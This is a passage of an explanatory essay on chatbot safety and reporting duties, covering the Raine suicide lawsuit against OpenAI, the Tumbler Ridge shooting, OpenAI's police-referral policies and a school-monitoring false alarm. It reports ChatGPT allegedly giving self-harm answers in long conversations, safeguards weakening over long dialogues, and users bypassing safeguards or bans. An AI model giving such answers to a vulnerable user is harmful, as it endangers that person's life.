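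OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 filing, it argued that Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* (2025) reported that OpenAI also argued he had repeatedly bypassed safeguards. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* adds that OpenAI cited its terms of service, which it said barred under-18s and the use of ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Whatever its legal force, a ban on minors is a poor safeguard if ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16, as the complaint alleges.

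ChatGPT could have both urged Raine to get help 100 times and given him the harmful answers that his parents allege. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", so ChatGPT might suggest a helpline at first but give an answer that breaks the rules many messages later. The complaint also cites OpenAI's tests, in which GPT-4o, the model Raine used, scored 100 percent on single requests for self-harm instructions but 73.5 percent in longer dialogues. The dialogues may have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI filed the chat logs under seal, so outsiders cannot check whether the suggestions to seek help became rarer as the harmful answers became more common.

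The two sides also disagree about why the conversations continued. The Raines' lawyers allege that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed ChatGPT not to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed suicide, in order to keep people using it. Such an instruction could also have been meant to avoid leaving a desperate person with nobody to talk to, but that would not explain why 377 flags led to no human review, if that is what happened. OpenAI also said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and that its classifier sometimes "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*.

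OpenAI has since added parental controls and set up an expert council on safeguards, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*. The lawsuit has moved slowly. In February 2026 a judge combined it with 11 others, over the Raines' opposition, and paused them all until the court assigned a new judge, according to the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen cases by July and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. In August the new judge was still approving the plaintiffs' legal team, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

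### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She shot her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at a school, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. OpenAI had already identified her account in June 2025 through "automated tools and human investigations", according to a company statement quoted in CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

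OpenAI banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months before a shooting in Canada. Employees discussed telling the police, but the company decided that the chats did not meet its threshold of an "imminent and credible risk", according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026). After the ban, the attacker kept using ChatGPT through other accounts, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the attack.

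The ban may even have made her harder to monitor. A new account has no history, so unless the developer can connect it to the old one, reviewers lose the evidence that first worried them. Court orders can have the same weakness. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that a California judge ordered OpenAI in April 2026 to keep an alleged stalker's account locked. Locking one account does not by itself prevent someone from opening another.

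OpenAI's staff may have applied their rule correctly when they decided not to call the police, even though the decision looks terrible in hindsight. The attack came almost eight months after the ban, so it may not have been imminent in the ordinary sense in June 2025. If so, the rule itself was at fault, because it excluded people who were dangerous but not about to act.

A looser rule would also produce many more mistaken reports. Suppose a company bans 5,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of those users would go on to attack someone. If it reported all 5,000, police would investigate 4,995 people who were not going to attack anyone. By the cost formula for thresholds, reporting them all would still be worthwhile if missing an attacker were more than 999 times as bad as reporting a harmless person. Many people would accept that ratio for a school shooting, but police with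 5,000 reports might not investigate the five future attackers thoroughly enough to stop them.

Outsiders cannot judge how clear the warning signs were without reading the shooter's chats. In September, while announcing a lawsuit in California, British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the chats to the province's government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In October, OpenAI asked a court to review an order by the province's privacy commissioner that the company hand over documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

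*OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province is suing OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities. Survivors and other plaintiffs have brought 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. In a case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It would be harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known about the danger in Tumbler Ridge, because its staff had considered calling the police. But if courts held companies liable only for dangers their staff had reviewed, companies would have a reason to review less.

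### New reporting rules and the privacy objection

Within weeks of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI said it had changed its rules and would have referred the attacker's messages to the police under the new ones (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages*, 2026). On 30 October, it reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). It also announced limits on what ChatGPT tells any user about past mass attacks, more cautious answers when recent chats show warning signs of violence, and plans to let ChatGPT end conversations with people who fixate on violence. OpenAI did not break down the referrals, so the public cannot tell how many concerned real dangers.

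One referral in 2026 led to a guilty plea in Florida. *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarises a USA Today report on the case. A 25-year-old man had told ChatGPT in detail how he planned to rape and kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, and in May federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office. Officers checked on the woman, who had saved many harassing and threatening messages from him, and arrested him. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking and two other felonies. The court withheld a formal conviction and gave him eight years' probation.

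This case was unusually clear because he had named a victim and a deadline, and her screenshots supported the evidence from ChatGPT. Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan. The same uncertainty makes successful prevention hard to prove from cases, whereas everyone can see a failure to prevent a shooting.

Opponents of broader reporting can argue that it turns a private conversation into possible police evidence. People use chatbots to talk about violent fantasies, draft crime novels and vent about their bosses. Some who want help controlling violent thoughts may stop asking for it if they fear a visit from the police. The direct risk to any one user is currently small. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so 200 referrals in a quarter are about one for every 4 million users. But the monitoring affects everyone, and a mistaken referral can seriously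 harm the person referred.

### A joke in a school chat

A school case from Tennessee shows how serious that harm can be. A person wrote the message involved, but a detector could make the same mistake with a chatbot conversation. According to Fortune (2025), a 13-year-old girl was chatting in August 2023 with classmates who had teased her about her tanned skin and called her "Mexican". WPLN reported that when a friend asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's".

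Gaggle, software that monitored the school's chats, flagged a girl's message, and police arrested her before the school day ended. Her family alleges in a lawsuit that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a juvenile detention centre (WUSF, 2025). Her mother called the message "wrong" and "stupid", but said the context showed it was not a threat.

The flag was correct under a rule against any statement of violent intent, but wrong under a rule against credible threats, because the earlier messages show that the girl was answering a taunt. Under either rule, the worst failure was in the response. A teacher who read the whole chat could have spoken to the girl and her parents about an offensive joke, and called the police only if something else suggested a real plan.

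Detailed reporting criteria would not necessarily have protected the girl. Her message named both a target group and a day, which can make a threat look specific and imminent. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, did not find an imminent risk in the chats of someone who later killed eight people. If a company lowered its reporting threshold after Tumbler Ridge without giving reviewers the surrounding conversation and time to read it, it would report more people like the girl in Tennessee.
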